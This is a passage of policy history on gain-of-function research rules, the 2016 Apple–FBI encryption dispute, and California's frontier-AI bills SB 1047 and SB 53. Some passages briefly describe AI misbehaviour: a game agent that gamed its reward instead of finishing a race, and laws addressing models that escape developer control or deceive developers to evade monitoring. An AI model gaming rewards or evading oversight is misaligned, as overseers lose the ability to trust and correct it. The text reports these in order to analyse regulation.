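In 2014 leading US government laboratories admitted a series of mistakes, none of which involved making a pathogen more dangerous. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1.

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread through the air in mammals. In genetics, "gain-of-function" is a broad term for changes that give an organism new or stronger properties, but policymakers used it for work that makes pathogens more harmful. In its announcement, the U.S. government (2014) cited "recent concerns regarding biosafety and biosecurity." NIH halted 18 projects at first and later exempted several on MERS.

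The accidents explain when the pause happened, but not why it targeted this kind of research. Alone, they were a reason to handle samples more carefully, and the White House ordered safety reviews that August. But scientists had been arguing about the bird flu experiments for three years, so critics of the research already had their case prepared. In July a group of them called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks. A rival group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that scientists could do such research safely. The missile crisis had created a similar opportunity for the fallout campaign in 1963.

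Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, but for HHS it lasted more than three years. The process included a symposium in December 2014, meant to give the public a forum for debate, which about 140 people attended and some 300 watched online. The 2011 dispute had attracted worldwide attention, but by this stage mostly specialists were following the subject.

Their work still produced the most general rules so far. In January 2017, days before Barack Obama left office, the White House told departments how to review such research. HHS adopted a matching framework in December under Donald Trump, so the policy changed little between a Democratic administration and a Republican one. The policy had begun with one virus, but the framework dropped the list of viruses and covered any research that scientists could reasonably expect to enhance a pathogen until it was likely to be both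 highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, whatever pathogen they had started with.

HHS reviewed only four proposals under it in seven years, approving two with changes, funding only the less risky parts of a third and rejecting the fourth. Epstein contrasts this with a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

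### Covid-19 and the parties

The pandemic at first took attention away from the rules. In January 2020 HHS asked the NSABB how open the government should be about its reviews, but then suspended the assignment so that members could work on Covid-19. The board did not return to it until February 2022. This is a clear example of crowding out among a few specialists whose time was already committed to the larger risk.

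The argument over where the virus came from then brought in many more people. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, where an institute studied and engineered bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. Many virologists concluded that the virus had passed from animals to people at a market. Others suspected that it had come from the institute. Epstein, writing five years after the outbreak, finds no definitive evidence either way. NIH maintains that the viruses in the project it funded were too different genetically to have become the one that causes Covid-19.

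At a Senate hearing on July 20, 2021, Republican senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, the head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, shouted at each other over Paul's claim that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, which Fauci denied. Epstein traces the quarrel to their different definitions of the term. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan research had done. Fauci meant work that required review under the 2017 framework, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan research did not. The officials who wrote that framework had avoided the term because it was ambiguous, but it had already entered public debate.

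Congress paid more attention than it had after 2011. In December 2022 it passed the first law to mention this class of research. The law required the White House to set a policy for all federally funded work. The following March the House voted 419 to 0 to declassify intelligence on possible links between the Wuhan institute and the pandemic. Members of both parties evidently wanted to know more, though they disagreed about whom to blame.

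The policy the Biden administration issued in May 2024 was stricter in most respects than the 2017 framework. It covered pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease, and removed exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. It also dropped the condition that an enhanced pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic, an omission Epstein calls difficult to explain. Institutions had a year to prepare before the policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025.

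On May 5 Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accuses the Biden administration of "recklessness" and says that Covid-19 revealed the risk of such research in places without adequate safeguards. The accusation works as a party cue, because a reader who knew only this text would think laboratory safety was a Republican cause that Democrats had neglected. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* shows how critics of the order could make a mistake of their own. Once the case for tighter rules depended on a contested account of Covid-19, people who rejected that account had a reason to distrust the rules.

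The policies don't divide neatly by party. Obama's government imposed the funding pause, Trump's first administration ended it for HHS, and Biden's widened the rules. An undated article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, *President Trump Should Reinstate President Obama’s Moratorium on Risky Biological Research*, says Obama acted "wisely". The parties were further apart on Fauci, China and the origin of the pandemic than on whether the government should restrict dangerous experiments. This is a judgement about politicians, though, and voters who hear mainly about blame may see a sharper divide between the parties.

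### Stricter rules that did not last

Two days after the order, NIH said it would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that universities had already drawn up procedures for a policy that would never take effect in its original form.

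The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write a replacement. The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Borderline projects go to a new review body, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

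On paper, this is much stronger than anything that came before, but it isn't clear that it will work better. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a public statement from ASM, the American microbiologists' society, saying that shutting down the broad categories of research would hinder the country's response to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would cause confusion. A researcher who cannot tell what a rule forbids may abandon harmless work or decide that the rule doesn't apply to them. The previous framework reviewed four projects in seven years, so a ban that depends on scientists to identify their own dangerous work could also miss much of it.

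Between 2012 and 2026 the government defined the research first by a list of pathogens, then by the pandemic potential of the result, and then by a list of outcomes with no list of pathogens. Laboratories had to relearn the rules each time, and a president can replace the current version as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. The 2022 law is modest and leaves the definitions to the White House, but it has lasted better, and both the 2025 order and the 2026 policy rely on it. Following Downs's advice to look for what outlasts the news coverage would mean favouring that law over the stricter policies.

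None of these policies directly controls experiments paid for entirely with private money. The government regulates possession of certain listed pathogens regardless of who funds the work, but its rules on enhancing pathogens are mainly conditions attached to grants. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research, and the 2026 policy again left the matter to a working group and stated that a complete ban would need a further law. Most virologists need public grants, so officials could respond to a dispute within months by changing the terms. AI labs raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted similar rules for them would have to pass a law or find other leverage, such as its own contracts.

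### The larger risk before and after 2011

Concern about dangerous research predates the bird flu papers. In 2004 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, published a report on biotechnology and terrorism that described a "dual use dilemma", and the government set up the NSABB the same year. Specialists therefore had an institution, a definition and a proposal, but little influence. Looking back on the decade in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall write that dual use was "largely ignored" until the H5N1 debate. The executive branch changed most, going from no general policy before 2012 to three measures on the subject by the end of 2013. Congress did not legislate until nine years later, after a pandemic had killed millions of people.

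This is good evidence that a dispute over specific items can draw attention to a wider risk, but weaker evidence that the attention would have lasted without further shocks. After the 2014 symposium, only a small circle was following the subject again, and that might not have changed if Covid-19 had not appeared in the same city as a coronavirus laboratory. The dispute did leave people who knew the subject and terms they could use in the next argument. The 2025 order condemned the previous administration's oversight but also borrowed from it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the outcomes listed in the order resemble those in the earlier dual-use policies.

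People's worries also changed. The 2011 dispute was mainly about terrorists following a published recipe. By 2015, Imperiale and Casadevall observed, the debate had largely moved from biosecurity to biosafety. After 2020 it centred on one possible accident in China. The 2026 policy devotes one of its two main categories to research abroad. Newer routes to the same danger have received less attention. The 2026 policy does not forbid scientists to design new pathogens on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The White House is to convene a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

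## Apple and the FBI, 2016

In February 2016, Apple publicly refused a court order to help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The case lasted six weeks and ended without a ruling.

The wider issue was encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Products increasingly encrypted user data automatically. The FBI complained that it was "going dark", meaning that agents could be unable to read data even when a judge had approved the search.

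### Six weeks in court

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people at an office gathering in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police the same day. Agents found Farook's work phone. The county owned it and agreed to a search, but Farook had locked it with a passcode, and ten wrong guesses might have made its data permanently unreadable. Apple gave the FBI the data it already held and offered technical advice, but refused to write software that would switch off the phone's protections.

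On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI. The government had requested the order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. Apple replied the same day with *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), which called for a public discussion and said the order had "implications far beyond the legal case at hand". Apple compared the software the FBI wanted to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks, and complained that the FBI had gone to a court instead of asking Congress for new powers.

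The Justice Department described a much smaller case. In its motion of February 19, reproduced in Baker's *OCR'd DOJ Motion to Compel Apple* (2016), it said the order concerned a single iPhone, Apple could keep possession of the software, and the company seemed worried about its "public brand marketing strategy". Two days later, FBI director James Comey wrote in *We Could Not Look the Survivors in the Eye* (2016) that the lawsuit was not an attempt to set a precedent, but that the American people should resolve the wider tension between privacy and safety. Both sides were therefore inviting a national debate about encryption, though they disagreed about whether this case would help settle it.

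The debate reached Congress on March 1, at a House Judiciary Committee hearing called *The Encryption Tightrope* (2016). Comey had said the week before that the order was "unlikely to be a trailblazer", but at the hearing he called a final ruling against Apple "potentially precedential", as Reuters noted in *Apple, FBI Face Off Before Congress on iPhone Encryption* (2016). He also acknowledged that the FBI might return to the courts for help with other devices. John Conyers, the committee's senior Democrat, said the case looked like "an end run around this Committee", because Congress had refused to give the FBI this power. Comey replied that he could not recall asking for a particular law, and that he should be fired if he had not tried to open the phone.

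The day before the hearing, a federal magistrate in New York had reached a different answer from Pym's, refusing to make Apple unlock an iPhone in a similar case. Pym was due to hear arguments on March 22, but on March 21 the government asked for a delay because an outside party might have a way into the phone. A week later the government reported that the FBI had the data. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, Pym withdrew her order on March 29. In the court's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), she denied both sides' motions as moot, meaning that nothing remained for her to decide, so neither side won the argument about principle. Apple said the case "should never have been brought", Courthouse News reported.

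### Who paid attention

Within a week of the order, 39 percent of American adults had heard a lot about it and 36 percent had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016), a telephone poll of 1,002 people. In total, 60 percent had heard little or nothing, slightly more than said the same a decade later about the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic, although the two polls may have worded the question differently.

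In the Pew poll, 51 percent thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not. People who had heard a lot about the dispute held much the same views as everyone else. So coverage doesn't seem to have pushed people strongly towards either side, though they may have learned something without changing their minds.

The poll can't show whether they did, because the question didn't mention encryption. Pollsters asked whether Apple should "unlock" the phone, but as WGBH (2016) pointed out, the judge had ordered Apple to remove protections so that the FBI could try to guess the passcode. According to Elmer-DeWitt (2016), internet polls that week strongly favoured Apple. If those polls let anyone take part, they may mostly have measured the enthusiasm of Apple's supporters.

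Public opinion differed modestly by party. Among people who identified with a party, 56 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats wanted Apple to unlock the phone. Among independents, 58 percent of those leaning Republican agreed, but only 34 percent of those leaning Democratic did. Counting leaners with their party gives about 57 percent for Republicans and 47 percent for Democrats. Politicians did little to widen this gap. Conyers and Bob Goodlatte, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, both defended strong encryption, while a Republican and a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee were drafting a bill to weaken it. Congress was divided more sharply by committee than by party, and Conyers told the hearing that decisions about surveillance belonged to his committee.

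Twenty-nine of the Judiciary Committee's 39 members came to the hearing, and Goodlatte had to ask photographers to clear the way before it started. He said that most people had never heard of the All Writs Act until the past week or so. One member used part of his five minutes to ask about Hillary Clinton's emails, but the opening statements were mainly about encryption. Goodlatte said that Farook's phone might not be an ideal case for setting a precedent, and that the question was too complex to leave to the courts.

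In Congress, a dispute about one phone led directly to discussion of the wider issue. This was easier than it would be for a dispute over AI and hacking, because Farook's phone was an example of the problem the FBI wanted Congress to solve, and anyone who understood the case understood much of the general question.

### A bill, a commission and a working group

Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the leaders of the Intelligence Committee, had been promising a bill since December 2015, according to Riana Pfefferkorn's *Here's What the Burr-Feinstein Anti-Crypto Bill Gets Wrong*. Their proposal therefore predated the Apple case, which gave them an unusually good opportunity to promote it. They published a draft on April 13, 2016, 15 days after Pym closed the case.

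The draft, the *Compliance with Court Orders Act of 2016*, covered far more than iPhones. It would have let courts order technology companies to provide data "in an intelligible format", which a company could not do if it had designed its product so that only the customer held the key. But a week before the draft came out, Fortune (2016) reported that the White House would neither support nor oppose the legislation, partly because federal agencies disagreed about encryption.

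The effort was dead by late May, according to sources quoted in *Push for encryption law falters despite Apple case spotlight* (Volz, Hosenball and Menn, 2016). Feinstein's Democratic colleagues on the committee and some important Republicans had backed away, and the House had never supported the idea. Officials at the CIA and the National Security Agency feared that a law would interfere with their own use of encryption. Even some supporters worried that a failed bill would help Apple in later court cases. Collier (2016) reported in September that the bill was not quite dead, but Congress passed no such law that year.

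In Kingdon's terms, Burr and Feinstein missed the policy window, because their draft was not ready while the case was in the news. An earlier draft would probably have failed too, because the dispute made the issue prominent without producing agreement on what to do. The agencies disagreed about the substance of the bill, and the leaders of the House Judiciary Committee were already defending strong encryption when attention peaked.

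Apple preferred a slower process, and on February 22 its chief executive, Tim Cook, urged the government to move the debate to Congress (Zillman 2016). Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a national commission of experts from technology, law enforcement and other fields, but Congress never created it.

In March 2016 the leaders of the House Judiciary and Commerce committees formed a working group of 12 members, six from each party. For six months, members and staff met dozens of companies, police forces, intelligence officials, academics and campaigners. Ten of the 12 members signed the *Encryption Working Group Year-End Report* (2016) on December 20, almost nine months after the case ended.

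The ten members wrote that the case had "reignited a decades-old debate", but most of their report dealt with other matters. They concluded that any measure that weakened encryption would harm the national interest. A requirement to give police access would bind only companies within the United States, and criminals could switch to foreign or free products. The members also found that locked phones were a bigger problem for small police departments than for intelligence agencies, which had more money and skill and were "going spotty", meaning that they had lost access to some communications but not all.

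The group suggested helping local police to request data that companies could already supply, and examining when the government could make suspects unlock their own phones. It also suggested writing rules for "legal hacking", in which investigators use existing flaws in a product, and deciding when they must tell the manufacturer about those flaws. The way the FBI got into Farook's phone had made that question more pressing. The group left all these suggestions to the next Congress.

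To make Apple cooperate, the government needed a court ruling or a new law, and by the end of 2016 it had neither. Changing the terms of grants, as officials had done after the bird flu dispute, would not have worked because Apple did not depend on federal grants.

### Whether the FBI wanted a precedent

Conyers suspected that the government had been waiting for a case like this one. At the hearing he cited a senior intelligence lawyer's email, which the *Washington Post* had reported before the attack. The lawyer wrote that Congress was hostile to restrictions on encryption but might change its mind after a terrorist attack, so there was value in keeping options open.

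Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, suspected that the head of the bureau's forensic unit had known of a way into the phone and kept quiet because he wanted a court ruling against Apple. Her concerns led the Justice Department's internal watchdog to investigate, and it published its findings as *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2018). The table compares the public case with what the investigators found had happened inside the bureau.

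| Date in 2016 | In public | Inside the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Comey tells a Senate committee that the FBI cannot get into the phone | Nobody has asked a unit with classified tools for help, according to its chief |
| February 11 | | A manager asks colleagues for "any kind of solution", and the chief of that unit begins calling outside companies |
| February 16 | The government tells the court it needs Apple's help | One company that the chief has contacted is almost 90 percent of the way to a method |
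| March 1 | Comey tells the House that the FBI needs Apple | The company is finishing its work |
| March 16 | | The company reports a possible solution |
| March 20 | | It demonstrates the method to the FBI's leaders |
| March 21 | The government asks the court to postpone the hearing | |

The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing method of unlocking the phone, and concluded that Comey's testimony and the first court filings were accurate when made. But the forensic unit had not searched properly before the government went to court. It had asked its partners which methods they already had, but not which ones their suppliers might soon finish. When the case collapsed, the unit's head complained to the colleague who had called the company, asking, "Why did you do that for?"

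The FBI disputed part of this account, saying the company had developed the method on its own and then come forward. The colleague who dealt with the company said it had set the work aside until he asked for it. Two other officials, including the disappointed unit head, gave testimony consistent with his version.

EFF (2018), a digital rights group that had backed Apple, argued that the findings supported its long-held view that the FBI cared more about the precedent than the phone. The findings support that view for one middle manager. The evidence is much weaker for the FBI's leaders, because the government told the court about the new method the day after those leaders saw it work. That doesn't prove they were indifferent to precedent, because the government's legal argument depended partly on Apple being the only way into the phone, and the government could not honestly have continued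 the case once it had another. There may also be an innocent reason why one unit did not consult the other, since an old Justice Department policy made it difficult to use classified tools in criminal cases.

Whatever the FBI's motives, the public had to judge the dispute without this information. In February 2016, voters had only the government's word that Apple's help was necessary, and the government had not asked the right people whether it was.

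### After the case closed

The case gave reporters a series of dates to cover, but the next one was cancelled when the FBI opened Farook's phone, much as the test ban had ended the regular news about fallout. Opening that phone did very little to resolve the wider problem of encryption. Comey had told the House that newer iPhones worked differently, so even the software he wanted from Apple would have been of limited use on them.

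Three-quarters of the country had heard of the dispute within a week, but there is little evidence that it gave the public a lasting understanding of encryption. The Pew poll came too early to measure that. A good test would have asked people months later what encryption does and who can get past it. The effect on legislators did outlast the case, but it was small for such a widely known dispute. It continued mostly in a working group of 12, which produced suggestions and no law.

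The fight probably also made it harder for the companies and the FBI to compromise. According to the Justice Department's motion, Apple had complied with court orders to extract data from older iPhones and first objected to one in 2015. After the case, Volz and colleagues reported, technology companies sped up their work on encryption, which left them with less data to hand over. Yet relations were better than the court papers suggested. Less than two weeks after the department accused Apple of protecting its brand, Comey told Congress that he did not question the company's motives.

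Some of the difficulty was technical. Security experts had argued for years that nobody could give the police access to encrypted devices without making it easier for criminals and foreign spies to get in. If they were right, no compromise was possible on that question, and calmer talks would have run into the same obstacle. The House working group reached bipartisan agreement by setting the question aside and looking for other ways to help the police.

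## State AI laws and the growth of party lines, 2024 to 2026

Neither party had a settled position on frontier AI when California debated SB 1047 in 2024, just as neither had one on encryption in 2016. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Democrats in Congress argued against it, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener. About two weeks after that, a White House adviser accused Anthropic, which had supported the new law, of frightening people to get regulation that suited the company.

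### A bill about catastrophe

SB 1047 addressed a general problem from the start, whereas people in the Apple and bird flu disputes had to generalize from one phone or two papers. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act would be a crime when committed by a person.

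Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety plan describing when it would do so. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have prohibited release and almost all internal use except training and testing. The limit on internal use was relevant to the risk of losing control of a model. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

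The bill's opening findings mention weapons and hacking but not superintelligence or extinction. However, the bill required developers to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours. These included the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if they raised the risk of critical harm. Anyone who read the bill would have learned that some people worry about AI acting on its own.

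The companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked for federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. OpenAI also warned that the bill could drive companies out of California. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint. Anthropic at first offered its support only if legislators changed the bill. After they adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

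Some of the opposition came from Wiener's own party. In a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. OpenAI complained about a patchwork of state laws more than a year before a Republican White House adopted the same complaint.

Much of the argument was about the bill rather than the danger from AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained that the bill had caused "commentary, consternation, and misconception". The committee had to explain that free models people downloaded would not contain a kill switch, because the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

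Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected to regulating models by their size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also opposed applying strict standards to a large model's simplest functions without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He preferred rules based on evidence, and pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks".

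Newsom's objection to regulating models by size has some force for misuse, since a small model trained on biology could help someone make a weapon. It has less force for loss of control, which requires a very capable system, because planned computing power is one of the few signs of how capable a model will be before it exists. His preference for addressing known risks is a greater obstacle, because nobody can show in advance that a danger without precedent is real. Newsom therefore narrowed the subject in his message, though he accepted that the larger danger deserved a law.

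### What the failed bill left behind

Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that it had brought AI safety "to forefront of a national movement". Neither statement is strong evidence that the bill raised attention, because Newsom had a reason to compliment a bill he was vetoing and the sponsors had a reason to claim that they had gained something despite the veto.

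Officials' later actions are better evidence. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then used its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, as they had SB 1047. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that July, describes the bill as "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047.

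The table compares SB 1047 with the final version of SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models that used over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers that used over 10^26 operations and had annual revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage in some cases | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
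| Safety plan | Required before training, with conditions for a shutdown | Required and published, but the company chooses its own standards |
| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use if an unreasonable risk remained | Release allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | None required, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
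| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |

Legislators weakened SB 53 further over the summer. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed audits from 2030 and a requirement that companies disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. By the time the committee met again on September 11, legislators had removed the audits to satisfy opponents and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's new summary no longer listed the shutdown disclosure. Under the bill, companies would send a state office summaries of the risks from models they used internally, and the office would keep the summaries confidential.

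Legislators removed most of the powers to prevent loss of control, but they kept the risk itself in SB 53 and described it more plainly than before. SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered crimes by a poorly supervised model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk adds a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report any loss of control that injures or kills someone, and any model that deceives them to get around monitoring outside a test, if the deception clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. If the dispute had narrowed the discussion to present harms, legislators would probably have removed these clauses first.

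In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to announce its support for SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the state senate. The senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. Democrats held 30 of its 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for it. Newsom signed the final bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

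SB 1047 almost certainly helped its successor, SB 53, despite being vetoed. Newsom created the working group to answer a question that his veto had left open. In Kingdon's terms, SB 1047 left advocates with a draft, sponsors and a governor who had publicly promised to act. It is much less certain whether SB 1047 raised attention among the general public, but SB 53 could pass without that because the people who mattered were legislators, a few companies and the governor.

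After the bird flu dispute, the federal rules became broader at almost every revision, whereas California's AI rules became weaker, plausibly because AI companies, unlike virologists, could threaten to leave the state. But the weaker law has lasted into a second year and has already made companies write about the larger risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic's plan, published shortly before the law took effect on January 1, 2026, covers loss of control along with cyberattacks and biological and nuclear threats.

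### Clark's speech and Sacks's accusation

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had reassured Neal Dunn at the House hearing in June 2025, gave a much more anxious speech at a conference in Berkeley that autumn. He published it on October 13 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). As a child, he recalled, he would see frightening shapes in his bedroom, turn on the light and find a pile of clothes. With AI, he argued, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature". He was optimistic that people could make AI work with them, but also "deeply afraid".

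Clark gave several reasons. Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of knowing that it was an AI tool. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written about a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles and repeatedly set its boat on fire instead of finishing the race, because this earned more points. Clark thought that language models trained to seem helpful had the same basic problem. He also saw AI beginning to write parts of the systems that would produce its successors, and could not rule out that a future system would want a say in its own design.

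His policy advice was mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and others. He thought the public should then force companies to publish information about whatever worried people, whether jobs, children's mental health or AI with the wrong goals.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The quarrel centred on state AI laws. The White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on them, which Anthropic had called "too blunt" and which failed in Congress. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) cites Bloomberg's view that Anthropic's support for SB 53 helped provoke the attack. In December 2025 Trump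 signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The case for regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry gets the government to write or enforce rules for its benefit instead of the public's. Strict rules can help a large company if obeying them costs every company about the same. If a safety law costs each AI developer $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue loses 0.1 percent of that revenue, while a start-up with $10 million loses half and may have to close.

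In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how a law can attract both moral supporters and people who profit from it. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the laws removed their legal competitors for a day. A large company can support a law on principle and also profit from it, so Sacks could be right about the effect of Anthropic's lobbying even if Clark was sincere about safety.

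Sacks also saw AI differently. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes his view that AI is in a "goldilocks" situation, in which it improves gradually, several companies compete, and predictions that it would destroy humanity or replace most workers have turned out to be wrong. If he is right, governments can deal with harms as they appear, and rules against a sudden catastrophe impose a real burden for little protection. The jump in hacking ability that Anthropic announced with Mythos in 2026 makes gradual progress harder to assume than it was in 2025.

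The argument against state laws doesn't depend on that forecast. If many states pass different AI laws, a company that sells nationally must follow either all of them or the strictest. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Sacks argued such a patchwork would slow American companies in a race with China, which he considered the only country able to beat them. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. The announcement of the signing, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), says that the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and calls SB 53 "a model for the nation to follow". People in Texas would in practice also live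 under such rules, though they had no vote on them.

A suspicious reader could cite Clark's own speech. He said a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that companies and officials should have policy ideas ready for one.

### The replies

SB 53 does not fit the theory of capture well, because its main duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. A developer with revenue below $500 million only has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, and only if it trains models at a scale few start-ups could afford. Legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, which exempted more of the small companies that Sacks said he wanted to protect.

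A weaker version of the charge remains plausible. The Assembly committee had noted that the risk assessments in SB 1047 broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little from a law that makes its competitors publish theirs. But such a law also prevents those competitors from gaining an advantage by neglecting safety, which is a legitimate purpose of regulation. Distinguishing between these two motives would require knowing whether Anthropic also supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals.

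Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and asked whether Sacks had published any proposal for the federal regulation he said was needed. Clark said Anthropic also preferred a federal law but had supported California's because Washington had not acted. On October 21 Amodei published a statement about "inaccurate claims" and said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. Nolan also reports that Sacks denied targeting the company. Sacks pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use, and said the company had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration.

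Albergotti, who has long experience of corporate public relations, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. He also reported criticism from the opposite direction by Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were worried but thought this made the company hypocritical, because its example makes building dangerous AI look acceptable for everyone.

In October 2026, after AI companies had issued even more serious warnings, critics repeated the charge in a broader form. Alexander replied that experts without ties to AI companies are just as worried as those inside them, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also argued that it would be very stupid to plot to gain customers or favourable laws by telling people your product may kill them.

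His evidence on timing is the most convincing. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a debate about how to reduce the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that competing companies might neglect safety and that he hoped they would cooperate. He also hired an adviser, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Amodei's company did not exist in 2013, so he could not have been planning to protect its market position then.

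The examples of outside experts are more mixed. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, worked at Google until he left in 2023 to warn about AI, so he was not fully an outsider. He did give up a position in the industry, though, and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Financial interests can therefore encourage people to offer reassurance about AI as well as to raise alarm.

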